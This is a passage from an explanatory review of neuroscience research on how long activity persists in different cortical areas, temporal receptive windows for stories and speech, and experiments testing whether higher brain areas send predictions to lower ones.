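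When Chaudhuri and colleagues sent a brief pulse into V1 of the model, activity there died away quickly, while traces in prefrontal areas lasted for seconds. They then took the model apart:

- Without the gradient of excitation, the range of timescales shrank drastically and no longer followed anatomical rank.
- When they kept the gradient but shuffled the long-range connections, the areas became much more alike and the hierarchy almost vanished.
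- With no long-range connections at all, each area's timescale simply reflected its rank.

The connections between areas can therefore preserve the hierarchy or blur it, and an area's rank alone predicts its timescale poorly. Even in the intact model, rank explained only a quarter of the variance in timescales when the input was visual. Area 8m, which helps control eye movements, ranks low but is slow because it belongs to a densely connected frontal group. Area TEpd ranks high but is fast because its strongest partners are visual areas. The order also changes with the input. When the pulse went to the somatosensory cortex instead, visual areas were slow because the signal reached them only through slower association areas.

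In this model, connections from higher to lower areas carry excitation rather than predictions, and no unit compares an input with an expectation. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite the 2008 proposal as a reason why a hierarchy of timescales might be useful to an animal, but their mechanism does not depend on that proposal.

Rudelt and colleagues reached a similar result with an even simpler network. Its units have no memory, and each active unit triggers m others on average in the next step. More recurrence (a larger m) lengthened the timescales. When the network's input was correlated in time, as a movie is, more recurrence also made single neurons less predictable, up to a point. This happened because recurrent activity dilutes the regularity of the input, so falling predictability is not necessarily a sign of predictive coding, in which each stage removes what the next could have predicted.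 The simulated timescales were about a tenth of the measured ones, so the network explains the direction of the trends but not their size.

The gradient in mice needs another cause, because mouse areas differ much less in spine counts than monkey areas do. Rudelt and colleagues suggest weaker inhibition in higher areas, where one class of inhibitory cell is scarcer. Later modelling, summarised in *Estimating fMRI Timescale Maps*, adds two other factors, which are differences between excitatory and inhibitory cells and a balance between distant excitation and local inhibition. Sarkar and Howard argue that higher levels of the cortex can integrate over longer stretches even if their cells are no slower.

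### Slowness from learning to reduce errors

The other explanation is based on prediction. *Local minimization of prediction errors drives learning of invariant object representations* (Brucklacher, Bohté and colleagues, 2023) presents a predictive coding network with three levels above its input. As in the listening bird, some cells hold estimates and others signal errors. Every level updates at the same rate, so the design does not make the higher levels slower.

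Brucklacher and colleagues trained the network on six-frame clips in which a handwritten digit or a toy moved, turned or changed size. The network carried its activity over from each frame to the next, and its connections changed to reduce the errors. After training on rotating digits, the estimates at the top level stayed correlated with their own past for much longer than those at the first level. They estimated the difference at about 7,400 update steps, which is longer than a whole clip (6,000 steps). They had to extrapolate curves that had not decayed by the end of the clip, so the order of the levels is more reliable than the exact size of the gap.

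The top level changes slowly because a rotating 6 is still a 6, so an estimate that stays the same can help to predict every frame. The estimates close to the image have to follow each movement. A control experiment supports this explanation, since no hierarchy of timescales developed when Brucklacher and colleagues trained the same network on single frames and reset its activity after each one.

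The "predictions" sent down here reconstruct the current image and do not forecast the next one. The results also differ from the recordings. Brucklacher and colleagues measured timescales while a clip was playing, and these became shorter when the clip ran faster, whereas in the mouse the gradient of decay constants hardly changed when a grey screen replaced the movie. Jiang and Rao's model comes closer, because its higher level stayed slower when its input was random noise, but that isn't the same as measuring spontaneous activity in an animal.

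On its own, the gradient at rest fits the circuit account better, but the two accounts could both be true. A brain that had learned to predict slow causes would need a physical way to hold its estimates steady, and strong local excitation could provide one. Rudelt and colleagues raise the reverse possibility, that slow activity generated inside a circuit helps it learn which features of a scene stay the same.

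### Mixed speeds within an area, and speeds that change

Recordings from single neurons show that neurons within an area differ in speed, although both accounts treat each area as having one speed. *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* describes how Cavanagh and colleagues repeated Murray and colleagues' fit for individual neurons. Many neurons were fast even in the anterior cingulate cortex, the slowest area in the monkey data. Zeisler and colleagues found a small group of fast neurons and a larger group of slow ones there in all three species.

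Single neurons can have several timescales too. In the survey by Shi and colleagues, half of the well-fitted neurons needed two exponential curves and about an eighth needed three. The slow timescales followed the same statistical distribution in every major brain structure, a power law with an exponent near 2, and the differences between regional medians came mostly from the fast timescales. "Higher areas are slower" may therefore be a poor description of how regions differ.

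Neurons that responded to the mouse's choice or reward had longer timescales than those that did not, while neurons that responded to the visual stimulus did not differ in timescale from the rest.

Soyuhos, Zirnsak and colleagues (2026), in *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex*, studied the frontal eye field, an area that directs gaze and attention, in two macaques. Its neurons fell into two groups, with average timescales of 27 and 103 milliseconds. The fast group responded more strongly when a stimulus first appeared, and the slow group carried more lasting information about which stimulus stood out. Soyuhos and colleagues then temporarily silenced the posterior parietal cortex, an earlier stage of the visual hierarchy, by cooling it. This lengthened timescales in the frontal eye field, especially in the fast group. An area's speed therefore depends partly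 on the input it receives, as in the model of Chaudhuri and colleagues.

Attention can also change timescales. *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention* reports this effect, and *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability* describes activity in the visual cortex as having a fast timescale of about 5 milliseconds and a slow one of about 100, of which only the slow one lengthened during attention. In the human recordings, prefrontal timescales lengthened while people held something in working memory. *Estimating fMRI Timescale Maps* notes that drugs such as the anaesthetic propofol also alter timescales. Murray and colleagues wrote in 2014 that their definition did not imply a fixed timescale under all conditions.

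### What the gradient leaves undecided

On average, neural activity persists longer in higher cortical areas than in lower ones. This trend appears in several species, both at rest and during stimulation, but it is looser than the first measurements suggested and does not extend to the brain as a whole.

Intrinsic timescales also match the timescales in the 2008 proposal poorly. In the monkey, the slowest area was only about five times slower than the fastest, whereas the proposed causes ranged from milliseconds to very long periods. Kiebel and colleagues assigned the most stable causes to the orbitofrontal cortex, but its neurons were no slower than those of the lateral prefrontal cortex and much faster than those of the anterior cingulate. This does not refute their proposal, which was about what areas represent, but it does mean that an area's intrinsic timescale can't be used as a measure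 of how long the causes it represents last.

Intrinsic timescales don't settle whether the cortex implements a generative model, because they describe only how a neuron's activity relates to its own past activity. A predictive network and a purely excitatory one can produce the same ordering of areas by timescale, so the ordering can't distinguish between them.

A more specific test might compare how long activity persists in error cells and estimate cells. In the network of Brucklacher and colleagues, the second-level error cells lost their correlation with the past much sooner than the estimate cells at that level, and this difference nearly disappeared after training on still frames. The fast and slow neurons in the frontal eye field look somewhat similar to these two groups. The fast neurons respond briefly to new stimuli and lie nearer the surface, where Friston and Kiebel placed the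 error cells, and the slow neurons lie deeper. But Soyuhos and colleagues warn that recording depth does not translate directly into cortical layers there, because the area lies in a fold. They also did not vary how expected a stimulus was, so the brief responses could equally come from fast cells that simply follow their input.

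## How much past speech each cortical area uses

An intrinsic timescale describes how long a neuron's activity depends on its own past, but not how much past input the neuron uses. Someone following a story has to connect the end of a sentence with its beginning, and the current scene with one from minutes ago. Some part of the brain must therefore respond to each new word in a way that depends on much earlier ones. An area's temporal receptive window is how far back this dependence reaches. Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011), in *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, borrowed the idea from vision, where neurons in higher areas respond to larger patches of the visual field. They asked whether responses in higher areas also depend on longer stretches of past input.

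### Comparing one listener's brain with another's

Too much happens in a film or a story for anyone to specify in advance what each brain area should be doing at each moment. Uri Hasson and colleagues instead used some viewers' brain activity to predict another's. They scanned people who were watching half an hour of the western *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. The signal within each area rose and fell together across viewers, in visual and auditory areas and in many frontal and parietal ones. Hasson (2025) recalls in *Uncovering a Timescale Hierarchy by Studying the Brain in a Natural Context* that he had expected every viewer to respond differently.

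The measure is the intersubject correlation. For one small cube of brain tissue, let rₖ(t) be the signal of listener k, and let r̄(t) be the average signal of all the other listeners, both with their means subtracted. Then

ρₖ = Σₜ rₖ(t) · r̄(t) / √(Σₜ rₖ(t)² · Σₜ r̄(t)²)

and the intersubject correlation is the average of ρₖ over all listeners. If the tissue follows the loudness of the voice, its signal rises at the same moments in everyone and the correlation is high. If it follows each person's private thoughts, the correlation is close to zero.

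In *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008), Hasson and colleagues showed viewers silent films forward, backward, or in shuffled pieces. According to the blog OnFiction (2009), these were two Chaplin films, cut into pieces of about 36, 12 and 4 seconds. The primary visual cortex and the motion area MT responded reliably to every version, but several higher areas did not. The superior temporal sulcus and the precuneus, an area on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, depended on about 12 seconds of past film. The frontal eye field and the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, depended on about 36 seconds.

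Lerner and colleagues did the same with speech. They scanned 15 people, and each version of the stimulus had usable data from 11 of them. The stimulus was a seven-minute true story that a performer had told to a live audience. They cut the recording into 608 words of about 0.7 seconds each, or 69 sentences of several seconds, or 11 paragraphs of about 38 seconds, and shuffled the pieces. They also played the whole recording backward. The areas that responded reliably to each version were:

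| Area | Backward | Shuffled words | Shuffled sentences | Shuffled paragraphs | Intact story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early auditory cortex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neighbouring part of the superior temporal gyrus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posterior superior temporal gyrus | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temporoparietal junction | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Precuneus | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
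| Medial prefrontal cortex | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The change from one row to the next was gradual, without sharp borders between areas. The temporoparietal junction responded to shuffled paragraphs, but more reliably to the intact story. Lerner and colleagues compared their map with the one from the films and found that the areas with long windows for sight and for sound overlapped mainly in the parietal lobe, so some of these areas handle long sequences whether they are seen or heard. The silent films had not produced reliable responses in frontal areas.

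### What a lost correlation means

Lerner and colleagues found that the signal fluctuated by the same amount in every version, even in areas where the correlation between listeners fell sharply. Those areas were as active as before, but their activity no longer followed the same course from one listener to the next.

Wandering attention is one possible reason that higher areas respond less alike across listeners when speech is jumbled. In figures that OnFiction reports from a related study, viewers' brains responded alike across more than 65% of the cortex during a Hitchcock film, but across less than 5% during an unedited shot of a New York park. Jumbled sentences may hold attention about as poorly as the park shot, and higher areas may depend more on attention than the early auditory cortex does. Lerner and colleagues' questionnaire after the scan confirmed that people had listened, but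 it can't rule out lapses in attention.

They also ran a second test that deals with this problem better. They put the brain responses to the shuffled sentences back into story order and compared them with the responses to the intact story. They left out sentences shorter than six seconds, nearly half of the total, because fMRI blurs activity over several seconds. In the posterior superior temporal gyrus the two matched, so this area responded to a sentence in much the same way whether it followed the right sentence or a random one. In the temporoparietal junction only the responses to reordered paragraphs matched those to the intact story, and in the medial prefrontal cortex neither the reordered sentences nor the reordered paragraphs produced a match.

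The second test is also closer to the definition of a window. The intersubject correlation compares people who heard the same shuffled recording, so an area that blended the last ten seconds of sound into its response would blend the same sounds in every listener and could stay reliable. A lost correlation therefore shows that an area needs coherent material, which isn't quite the same as showing how far back its response reaches. *Temporal integration in human auditory cortex is predominantly yoked to absolute time* (Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the primary auditory cortex, which is unaffected when sound is shuffled in pieces as short as 30 milliseconds, although its window is longer.

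The method is also coarse, because it can only place a window between two of the piece lengths tested. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* uses scans of 12 people who watched the film *Dog Day Afternoon*. It counts tissue as having a short window if its correlation exceeds 0.2 even when the film is cut into pieces of 0.5 to 1.6 seconds. The next pieces up are 7 to 22 seconds long. A different threshold or set of piece lengths would move the borders on the map.

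The cuts also confound duration with content. Mecklenbrauck and Schubotz (2026) note in *Time points or plot points* that a longer piece of film usually has more content. An area that seems to need 38 seconds of story may instead need a certain amount of plot, which took this storyteller 38 seconds to tell. Lerner and colleagues expected windows to depend on content and so lengthen as speech slows, because a sentence spoken at a third of its normal speed is still easy to understand.

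### Milliseconds or words

Norman-Haignere and colleagues tested that expectation in the auditory cortex by recording from electrodes in the brains of 15 neurosurgical patients, which avoids the blurring of fMRI.

Their method compares the brain's responses to the same segment of speech in two different surroundings, for example inside its original sentence and between random other segments. Suppose the segment lasts 300 milliseconds and the tissue under an electrode has a window of 100 milliseconds. At some moment the window lies entirely inside the segment, and the two responses should then be identical. If the window is 500 milliseconds long, it always includes some of the surrounding sound, so the responses never fully match. The shortest segment that gives matching responses therefore indicates the length of the window. The segments ranged from 37 milliseconds to 3 seconds.

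They played the speech in a compressed and a stretched version, with the pitch unchanged, so that every sound, syllable and word lasted three times as long in one as in the other. If w is the length of a window, its dependence on the units of speech is

index = log(w_stretched / w_compressed) / log 3

A window that always covers one word would triple in duration, giving an index of 1. A window of fixed duration would have an index of 0.

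The median index was 0.04, meaning that windows were only about 4% longer for the stretched speech. Windows were longer farther from the primary auditory cortex, with medians of 80, 130 and 272 milliseconds in three successive bands of tissue, but the longer windows were no more tied to the units of speech than the short ones. The auditory cortex therefore has a hierarchy of windows whose levels differ in absolute duration.

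Norman-Haignere and colleagues applied the same test to DeepSpeech2, an artificial network that transcribes speech. The windows of its early layers had fixed durations, while those of its later layers stretched with the words. The stretching appeared only after training, which used speech at natural speeds. So the test can detect windows that follow the units of speech, and learning to recognise speech can produce them, but the auditory cortex doesn't seem to have them.

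Norman-Haignere (2025, *Nature Neuroscience*) reported that the result also held for naturally fast or slow speech, which addresses the concern that uniformly stretched speech sounds artificial. *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information* reports the same pattern in ferrets. The windows of single neurons did not change when the experimenters stretched or compressed speech and ferret calls by a factor of two. An earlier version, *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within constrained temporal windows*, reports windows of about 15 to 150 milliseconds, which were two to three times longer outside the primary auditory cortex than inside it.

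If windows have fixed durations, each one contains more words when speech is faster. Listeners can still understand fast speech, and Norman-Haignere and colleagues suggest that the longest auditory windows cover several speech sounds even when the speaker is slow. Higher areas may then align with words and sentences. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Millisecond Windows of Time May Be Key to How We Hear*, Nima Mesgarani, the study's senior author, says that the auditory cortex provides "a consistently timed stream of information" for higher regions to interpret.

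The experiment could not test those higher regions because it had too few long segments to measure windows of several seconds, so what Lerner and colleagues expected could still be true of the temporoparietal junction or the prefrontal cortex. For the auditory cortex, the result fits the circuit account of slowness better than an account in which each level tracks one kind of unit. If an area held on to each word until it ended, it would still be using the word's first sound when the last one arrived, so its window would have to lengthen with the word.

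### Building up context and dropping it

Cortical areas also differ in how quickly earlier speech stops affecting their responses. Chien and Honey (2020), in *Constructing and Forgetting Temporal Context in the Human Cerebral Cortex*, had two groups of people listen to the same part of a story after hearing different material. The groups' brain responses differed at first, because the earlier material still affected them, and then gradually converged. Responses converged first in sensory areas and took more than ten seconds to converge in some higher areas.

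A leaky unit with a large time constant would also build up context slowly, but it would lose old context just as slowly. Chien and Honey tested this by giving the groups the same material first and different material afterwards. Higher areas built up context slowly but could drop it quickly. The data fitted a model in which every area combines its stored context with the input at every moment, and the size of its local prediction error controls how much weight the input gets. When the story changes abruptly, the error is large and the input replaces the old context.

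A higher area may instead keep its context unchanged until an event in the story ends. Schmitt, Erb and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales*, compared this rule with continuous updating. They trained two five-layer artificial networks to predict the next word, using more than 130 million words of text. In one, every layer updated with every word. In the other, a layer kept its state unchanged until the layer below signalled a boundary.

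They then scanned 34 people who listened to a one-hour story over distracting sounds. For each of the story's roughly 9,000 words, they calculated each layer's surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability of the word given only that layer's context. Free energy is an upper bound on surprisal. For each layer, they looked for the place in the temporal and parietal cortex where activity rose most with that layer's surprisal.

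With the boundary network, the peak for each higher layer's surprisal was further up towards the parietal lobe, by about 12 millimetres per layer in the left hemisphere. With the continuous network, the peaks were in no consistent order. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts speech from context that it updates sparsely, at event boundaries.

Their evidence for the boundary rule is weaker than this contrast suggests. The two networks predicted the next word about equally well (13% correct for the continuous network and 12% for the boundary network), and both helped to predict how fast another 26 people read the story. The continuous network better accounted for activity in the early auditory cortex. The boundary network seemed slightly better in some higher areas, but the difference was not significant.

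The two networks also differed in more than their update rule. Schmitt and colleagues measured the networks' windows by scrambling their input, much as Lerner and colleagues had done with people. In the boundary network, the higher layers gained more from long stretches of intact text. In the continuous network they did not, so its layers had no hierarchy of windows that could have matched the cortex. The missing sequence may be due to this lack of hierarchy and not to continuous updating. A better comparison would use a network that updates at every word and still has longer windows in its higher layers, as in Chien and Honey's account.

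Their experiment compared both networks with the same brain areas, so it also does not show that some areas update continuously while others wait for boundaries. For the auditory cortex, Norman-Haignere and colleagues rule out one simple boundary rule, in which a window grows with the time since the last boundary. Under that rule, stretching speech would have lengthened the windows, because it puts boundaries further apart.

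Work with large language models also suggests that the brain condenses earlier speech as it listens. *Incremental accumulation of linguistic context in artificial and biological neural networks* (Tikochinski et al., 2025) used language models to predict brain activity in 219 people who listened to stories during scans. Although these models can take in thousands of words at once, they predicted the activity well only when given no more than a few dozen words of context. Adding a running summary of the earlier story improved the predictions for higher areas with long windows. An area could therefore have a window of several minutes while storing only a summary of the speech.

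### Long windows from equal time constants

Long windows do not necessarily imply slow neurons. In Sarkar and Howard's network, every layer had the same time constants, yet the windows grew from layer to layer.

A chain of equally fast stages can do something similar. Suppose, for illustration, that each stage responds to the last 100 milliseconds of the stage below. The first stage then depends on 100 milliseconds of sound, the second on up to 200 and the fourth on up to 400. In the network of Sarkar and Howard, the span grew much faster, by roughly four to five times per layer, because each layer also summarises. For each feature, a layer has 50 units with time constants from 1 to 81 symbols, which together record what happened and how long ago. The layer searches this record for patterns and passes on the best match, but not exactly when the pattern occurred. Three "letters" can thus become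 a single event for the next layer, which can combine three such events.

Sarkar and Howard measured the windows by putting each layer's responses to shuffled input back into the original order, much as Lerner and colleagues did in their second test, and got a similar result. Units in the top layer had become selective for particular "sentences" and "paragraphs" of the artificial language, while units in the first layer responded only to single symbols.

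Even the first layer had units slow enough to span a whole sequence, so the result does not show that fast units alone can produce long windows. Sarkar and Howard made the layers equal as a control, and they expect the slowest time constants to lengthen up the hierarchy in a real brain. The language was also tiny, with nine sequences to tell apart.

Their network suggests how listeners could cope with fast and slow speech if the windows of neurons are fixed. The units' time constants are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. When the input runs at half speed, the same pattern of activity appears one place further along the row, in units with twice the time constant. A layer that recognises the pattern wherever it appears needs no retraining. A recurrent version of the network that learned the sequences at one speed still classified them perfectly when they ran 729 times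 slower. Its units kept the same time constants at both speeds, just as neurons' windows stayed fixed in the ferret recordings.

The long windows in the temporoparietal junction and the prefrontal cortex could therefore come from slower neurons, a longer chain of processing stages, or both. Hasson also leaves open whether the hierarchy is built into brain circuits or emerges as the brain learns the many timescales of the world. The windows in DeepSpeech2 lengthened mostly through training, so learning can at least produce such a hierarchy.

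Lerner and colleagues linked their findings to the 2008 proposal of Kiebel and colleagues. They suggested that areas with longer windows might also predict further ahead, and left the test to later studies. Their own experiment could not test this, because shuffled speech would disrupt the reliable response of an area whether it predicted the future or only summarised the past. Schmitt and colleagues came closer by modelling predictions directly. In the left hemisphere, surprising words strengthened the coupling between areas associated with neighbouring timescales, and they found no difference in strength between the upward and downward directions. Such coupling would be expected under predictive coding, but it does not show what information the areas exchange.

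## Whether higher cortical areas predict lower ones

Slow activity and long receptive windows in higher cortical areas do not show that these areas predict lower ones. Testing this requires an input that is ordinary over a few hundred milliseconds but surprising over a longer period.

*Evidence for a hierarchy of predictions and prediction errors in human cortex* (Wacongne, Labyt and colleagues, 2011) reports a local–global experiment in which people heard sequences of five tones. Each tone lasted 50 milliseconds and a new one started every 150 milliseconds, so a sequence lasted 0.65 seconds. The five tones were either identical (xxxxx) or ended with a different one (xxxxY). In each block of about three minutes, one sequence was common and the other was rare, and which one was common changed between blocks.

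The listener can pick up a short-range rule, that the next tone will be like the last few, and a long-range rule, that the sequence will be the usual one. The fifth tone can break either rule, both or neither:

| Sequence heard | Usual sequence in the block | Rule broken | Level where predictive coding expects an error | Extra response expected from adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xxxxx | xxxxx | Neither | None | No |
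| xxxxY | xxxxx | Both | Lower and higher | Yes |
| xxxxY | xxxxY | Short-range | Lower only | Yes |
| xxxxx | xxxxY | Long-range | Higher only | No |

Adaptation is the main rival explanation. Neurons respond less and less to a repeated tone, and a new tone reaches neurons that have not adapted, so adaptation can produce a larger response to Y without any prediction. It does not explain an extra response to a fifth x, so the bottom row of the table distinguishes the two explanations.

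Predictive coding models that row with two levels. The lower level predicts each tone from the few before it, so Y always causes an error there. In a block where xxxxY is usual, the higher level has learned to predict this error and cancels it before it travels further up. If a fifth x arrives instead, the lower level produces no error, and the higher level's prediction is wrong. The error about the whole sequence should therefore appear later than the error about the tone, and further from the auditory cortex.

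### Two errors and a missing tone

Wacongne and colleagues used EEG and MEG to record the electrical and magnetic fields around the heads of ten listeners. When the fifth tone differed from the first four, it produced an extra response that peaked at about 120 milliseconds and came mainly from the auditory cortex. This response appeared in both kinds of block but was smaller where Y was the usual ending. Breaking the long-range rule produced a later response, starting at about 300 milliseconds, across frontal, parietal and temporal areas. The late response also followed the rare xxxxx, even though neurons should have been most adapted to its last tone.

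The smaller response to an expected Y is ambiguous, as Wacongne and colleagues acknowledge. Y follows x more often in the blocks where it is expected, so a lower level that only counted transitions would also produce a smaller error, without predictions from a higher level.

The experimenters therefore left out the fifth tone in one sequence out of ten. The listener then heard xxxx in both kinds of block, but had been expecting a fifth x in one and Y in the other. Under predictive coding, the omission should cause a larger response when Y was expected, because it violates both the expectation of a tone and the expectation that the tone would differ from the first four. Adaptation does not predict this difference. Its defenders have suggested that the rhythm of the earlier tones sets up an oscillation that rebounds in the silence, but such a rebound should be the same in both blocks, or larger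 in the more regular xxxxx blocks.

The response to the missing tone came about 100 milliseconds after the tone was due, much like the burst in the simulated bird when its song broke off. The response was larger when Y was expected, and this difference came from an area about two centimetres further forward in the temporal lobe than the basic omission response.

This is the experiment's best evidence for a hierarchy of predictions, but it is rather thin. The difference between the two omissions was significant in only two of the three types of sensor, with P values of 0.03 and 0.042, and in time windows that did not overlap (109–130 milliseconds in the EEG and 68–80 in the MEG). A study of marmosets, *Constructing the hierarchy of predictive auditory sequences in the marmoset brain*, also suggests such a hierarchy. On fMRI scans, a missing fifth tone activated part of the auditory cortex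 when the animals had learned to expect Y, but mainly prefrontal, cingulate and inferior temporal areas when they had learned to expect x. The two maps used different statistical thresholds, so they can only be compared roughly.

### Tracing the errors in two monkeys

Chao, Takaura and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Cortical Networks for Hierarchical Prediction and Prediction Error*, looked for the route that prediction errors take. They placed 128 electrodes over almost the whole right hemisphere of two macaques, which listened passively with their gaze fixed. After an initial run of 20 trials, the usual sequence made up 80% of trials. The design included no omission trials.

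Instead of choosing areas and frequencies in advance, they pooled the differences between trial types from all the electrodes and let a statistical procedure break them into components. It found three in each monkey:

- Fast activity (above 40 hertz) in the early auditory cortex, just after a fifth tone that differed, whether or not it was the usual ending.
- Fast activity slightly later, mainly in the anterior temporal cortex, when the long-range rule was broken.
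- A drop in slow rhythms (below 30 hertz), strongest in the prefrontal cortex, following the same violations.

Chao and colleagues interpret these as the lower error, the higher error and an update to the predictions. To check the direction of the update, they used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps forecast another. About 200 milliseconds after the fifth tone, the influence in the slow rhythms ran from the prefrontal to the temporal cortex.

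Across trials, a larger lower-level error also went with a larger higher-level error, and a larger higher-level error with a larger update. When a trial broke both rules, the size of its update was correlated with the sizes of both errors on the next trial. This would be expected if the update changed what the temporal cortex predicted next, although changes in the animal's alertness might also link neighbouring trials.

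The most direct sign of anticipation came from the opening run of 20 repetitions. Slow rhythms in the prefrontal cortex changed between the start and end of the run, and the difference appeared as early as the end of the first tone, well before the fifth. So the frontal lobe had learned something about the sequence, but the recordings do not show that it predicted which tone would come.

The early auditory signal is weaker evidence, because adaptation would produce it on exactly the same trials. *A quantitative model reveals a frequency ordering of prediction and prediction-error signals* reports that a two-level, two-way predictive model described human EEG data best, but the model excludes adaptation "for simplicity", so its fit can't settle whether adaptation explains the early signal.

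### Forecasts while listening to stories

The tone experiments use a rule that lasts less than a second. Lerner and colleagues had suggested that areas with windows of many seconds might also predict further ahead. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) tested this in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, using fMRI scans of 304 people who had listened to spoken stories for an average of 26 minutes each.

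They fed the same stories to GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word, and took the activity X of its eighth layer at every word. A linear regression then predicted the signal in each small cube of brain from X. The correlation between predicted and measured signals, on parts of the recordings left out of the fit, is the brain score R(X). Next they added a forecast window X̃⁽ᵈ⁾, which holds the model's activity for seven consecutive words, the last of them d words in the future. The forecast score is the gain:

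F⁽ᵈ⁾ = R(X ⊕ X̃⁽ᵈ⁾) − R(X)

where ⊕ means that the regression gets both sets of numbers. If a region's signal already reflects upcoming words and X doesn't, the gain should be positive.

Adding forecasts raised the average brain score most, by 23%, when they reached eight words ahead, or about 3.15 seconds. The best forecast distance was longer in frontal and parietal regions than in temporal ones, and forecasts from deeper layers of GPT-2 worked best for the frontal and parietal regions. Forecasts of meaning helped most at eight words ahead, and forecasts of grammar at five.

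The ordering agrees with Lerner and colleagues' suggestion, but the differences are small. The forecast distance was only 0.9 words longer in the inferior frontal gyrus than in the anterior superior temporal sulcus. At 2.54 words per second, that is about a third of a second, and the scanner took one image every 1.5 seconds. By contrast, the receptive windows in the shuffled-story experiment ranged from less than a second to minutes.

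Adding upcoming words can also improve the correlation without any prediction by the brain. If a scene in a story takes place at the dentist, the next eight words will probably include "drill" or "teeth", so they describe the current topic, perhaps better than GPT-2's activity at the current word does. A brain region that only kept track of the topic would then correlate with the upcoming words. Caucheteux and colleagues found that adding past words helped less, but GPT-2's activity already reflects those words, so they have less to add.

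When the researchers replaced the real future words with words that GPT-2 generated itself, the gain in the match to brain activity was lower but similar, so it does not depend on information that no listener could have. They also retrained GPT-2 to predict its own eighth-layer activity eight words ahead, as well as the next word. This version receives only past words, and it matched activity in frontal and parietal regions better, by a little over 2%, with no significant gain in auditory areas. Both results are consistent with a brain that forecasts, but also with one that keeps a good summary of the story. The method does not measure signals going down the hierarchy or errors coming up.

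A later paper co-authored by King, *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain* (Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues, 2025), found that brain patterns for abstract features of speech shift more slowly than those for sounds. This supports the gradient of speeds, but a listener's brain could have that gradient without predicting anything.

### What single neurons do

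EEG, MEG, fMRI and electrodes on the brain's surface all pool the activity of many cells, and much of what they detect is the input reaching an area. If the prefrontal cortex sent a message to the auditory cortex, these methods might detect it there even if no auditory neuron changed its firing. *Predictive coding* (Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos, 2025) compares studies that used pooled signals with studies that recorded spikes, the output of individual neurons. Pooled signals show responses to broken long-range rules in both sensory and higher areas. Spike recordings in monkeys show no robust responses of this kind in early or middle sensory areas.

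*Adaptation, not prediction, drives neuronal spiking responses in mammalian sensory cortex* (Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extensive test, in 16 mice and two macaques. André Bastos led both this study and the review. He had helped to build the theory they criticize, as lead author of a 2012 proposal for how the layers of the cortex carry out predictive coding.

Mice and monkeys saw four striped patterns in a row, each for half a second with half-second gaps. The fourth had a different tilt (xxxY). Before any recording, mice saw this sequence 2,000 times over five sessions and monkeys saw it 2,850 times over three. On the recording day, xxxx replaced it in a fifth of the trials. In a separate control block, xxxx was the normal sequence, so the same fourth x was unexpected in one block and expected in the other. Westerberg and colleagues compared the responses to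 the fourth x in the two blocks, after subtracting the response to the third pattern to allow for drift between blocks. The animals' pupils reacted to the unexpected x, which suggests that the animals noticed it.

The tilted pattern Y increased the firing of about half of all neurons, even though thousands of trials had made it predictable. This increase began in the primary visual cortex (V1) and moved up the hierarchy. Only about 6% of the neurons in the mouse visual cortex responded to the unexpected x, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag nearly that many by chance.

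Averaged over all its neurons, only three of the six mouse areas responded to the unexpected x, and the higher areas came first:

| Species | Area | Response to the unexpected x begins (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Anteromedial (high) | 336 |
| Mouse | Posteromedial (high) | 384 |
| Mouse | Lateromedial (lower) | 394 |
| Macaque | Frontal eye field | 32 |
| Macaque | V3 (visual) | 91 |
| Macaque | Prefrontal cortex | 128 |
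| Macaque | MT (visual motion) | 160 |

V1 and V2 did not respond in the monkeys. The 32 milliseconds in the frontal eye field is about the earliest that any visual signal reaches the cortex, so part of that difference may have been anticipation that began before the pattern appeared.

Chao and colleagues found the reverse order for sound, with the temporal cortex signalling the error before the prefrontal cortex reacted. Westerberg and colleagues also looked at two types of inhibitory cell that might subtract predictions. If they did, their activity should fall when a prediction fails, but neither type showed this drop.

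Drugs offer another way to distinguish between the accounts. Gabhart and colleagues describe recordings from macaques under the anaesthetic propofol, which nearly silenced the frontal eye field. Neurons in the auditory cortex still responded to a tone that broke the short-range rule, so this response does not need expectations from the frontal lobe. Researchers could decode signals about the long-range rule from the frontal eye field in awake animals, but decoding fell to chance under propofol.

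Recordings from inside the human brain fit this division. In *Hierarchy of prediction errors for auditory events*, both temporal and frontal cortex responded to deviant tones, but only fast activity in the frontal cortex differed between predictable and unpredictable deviants.

The latest version of the preprint by Westerberg and colleagues puts less emphasis on adaptation. They first posted it in October 2024 as *Stimulus history, not expectation, drives sensory prediction errors in mammalian cortex*, gave it the title about adaptation in January 2025, and had renamed it *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking* by September 2025. The January version reported weak responses to the unexpected repetition in V3, MT and the lateromedial area as well as in higher areas, but the September version describes these responses as exclusive to higher areas. It also reports that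 the predictable Y still dominated more than half of the neurons in higher areas.

### How much of the theory survives

The lack of an error signal in V1 does not by itself refute a hierarchical model with slow and fast levels. In the two-level model of Chao and colleagues, a fifth x breaks only the long-range rule, so it causes no error at the lower level, and Y still causes an error there even when it is expected. Westerberg and colleagues tested a stronger version, in which every area takes part and a well-learned Y should cause hardly any response.

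The strong response to Y in higher areas is harder to explain, since those areas should have cancelled it. The order of the responses is also a problem, because an error that starts in the frontal lobe and then reaches the visual cortex looks more like a message going down the hierarchy than one going up.

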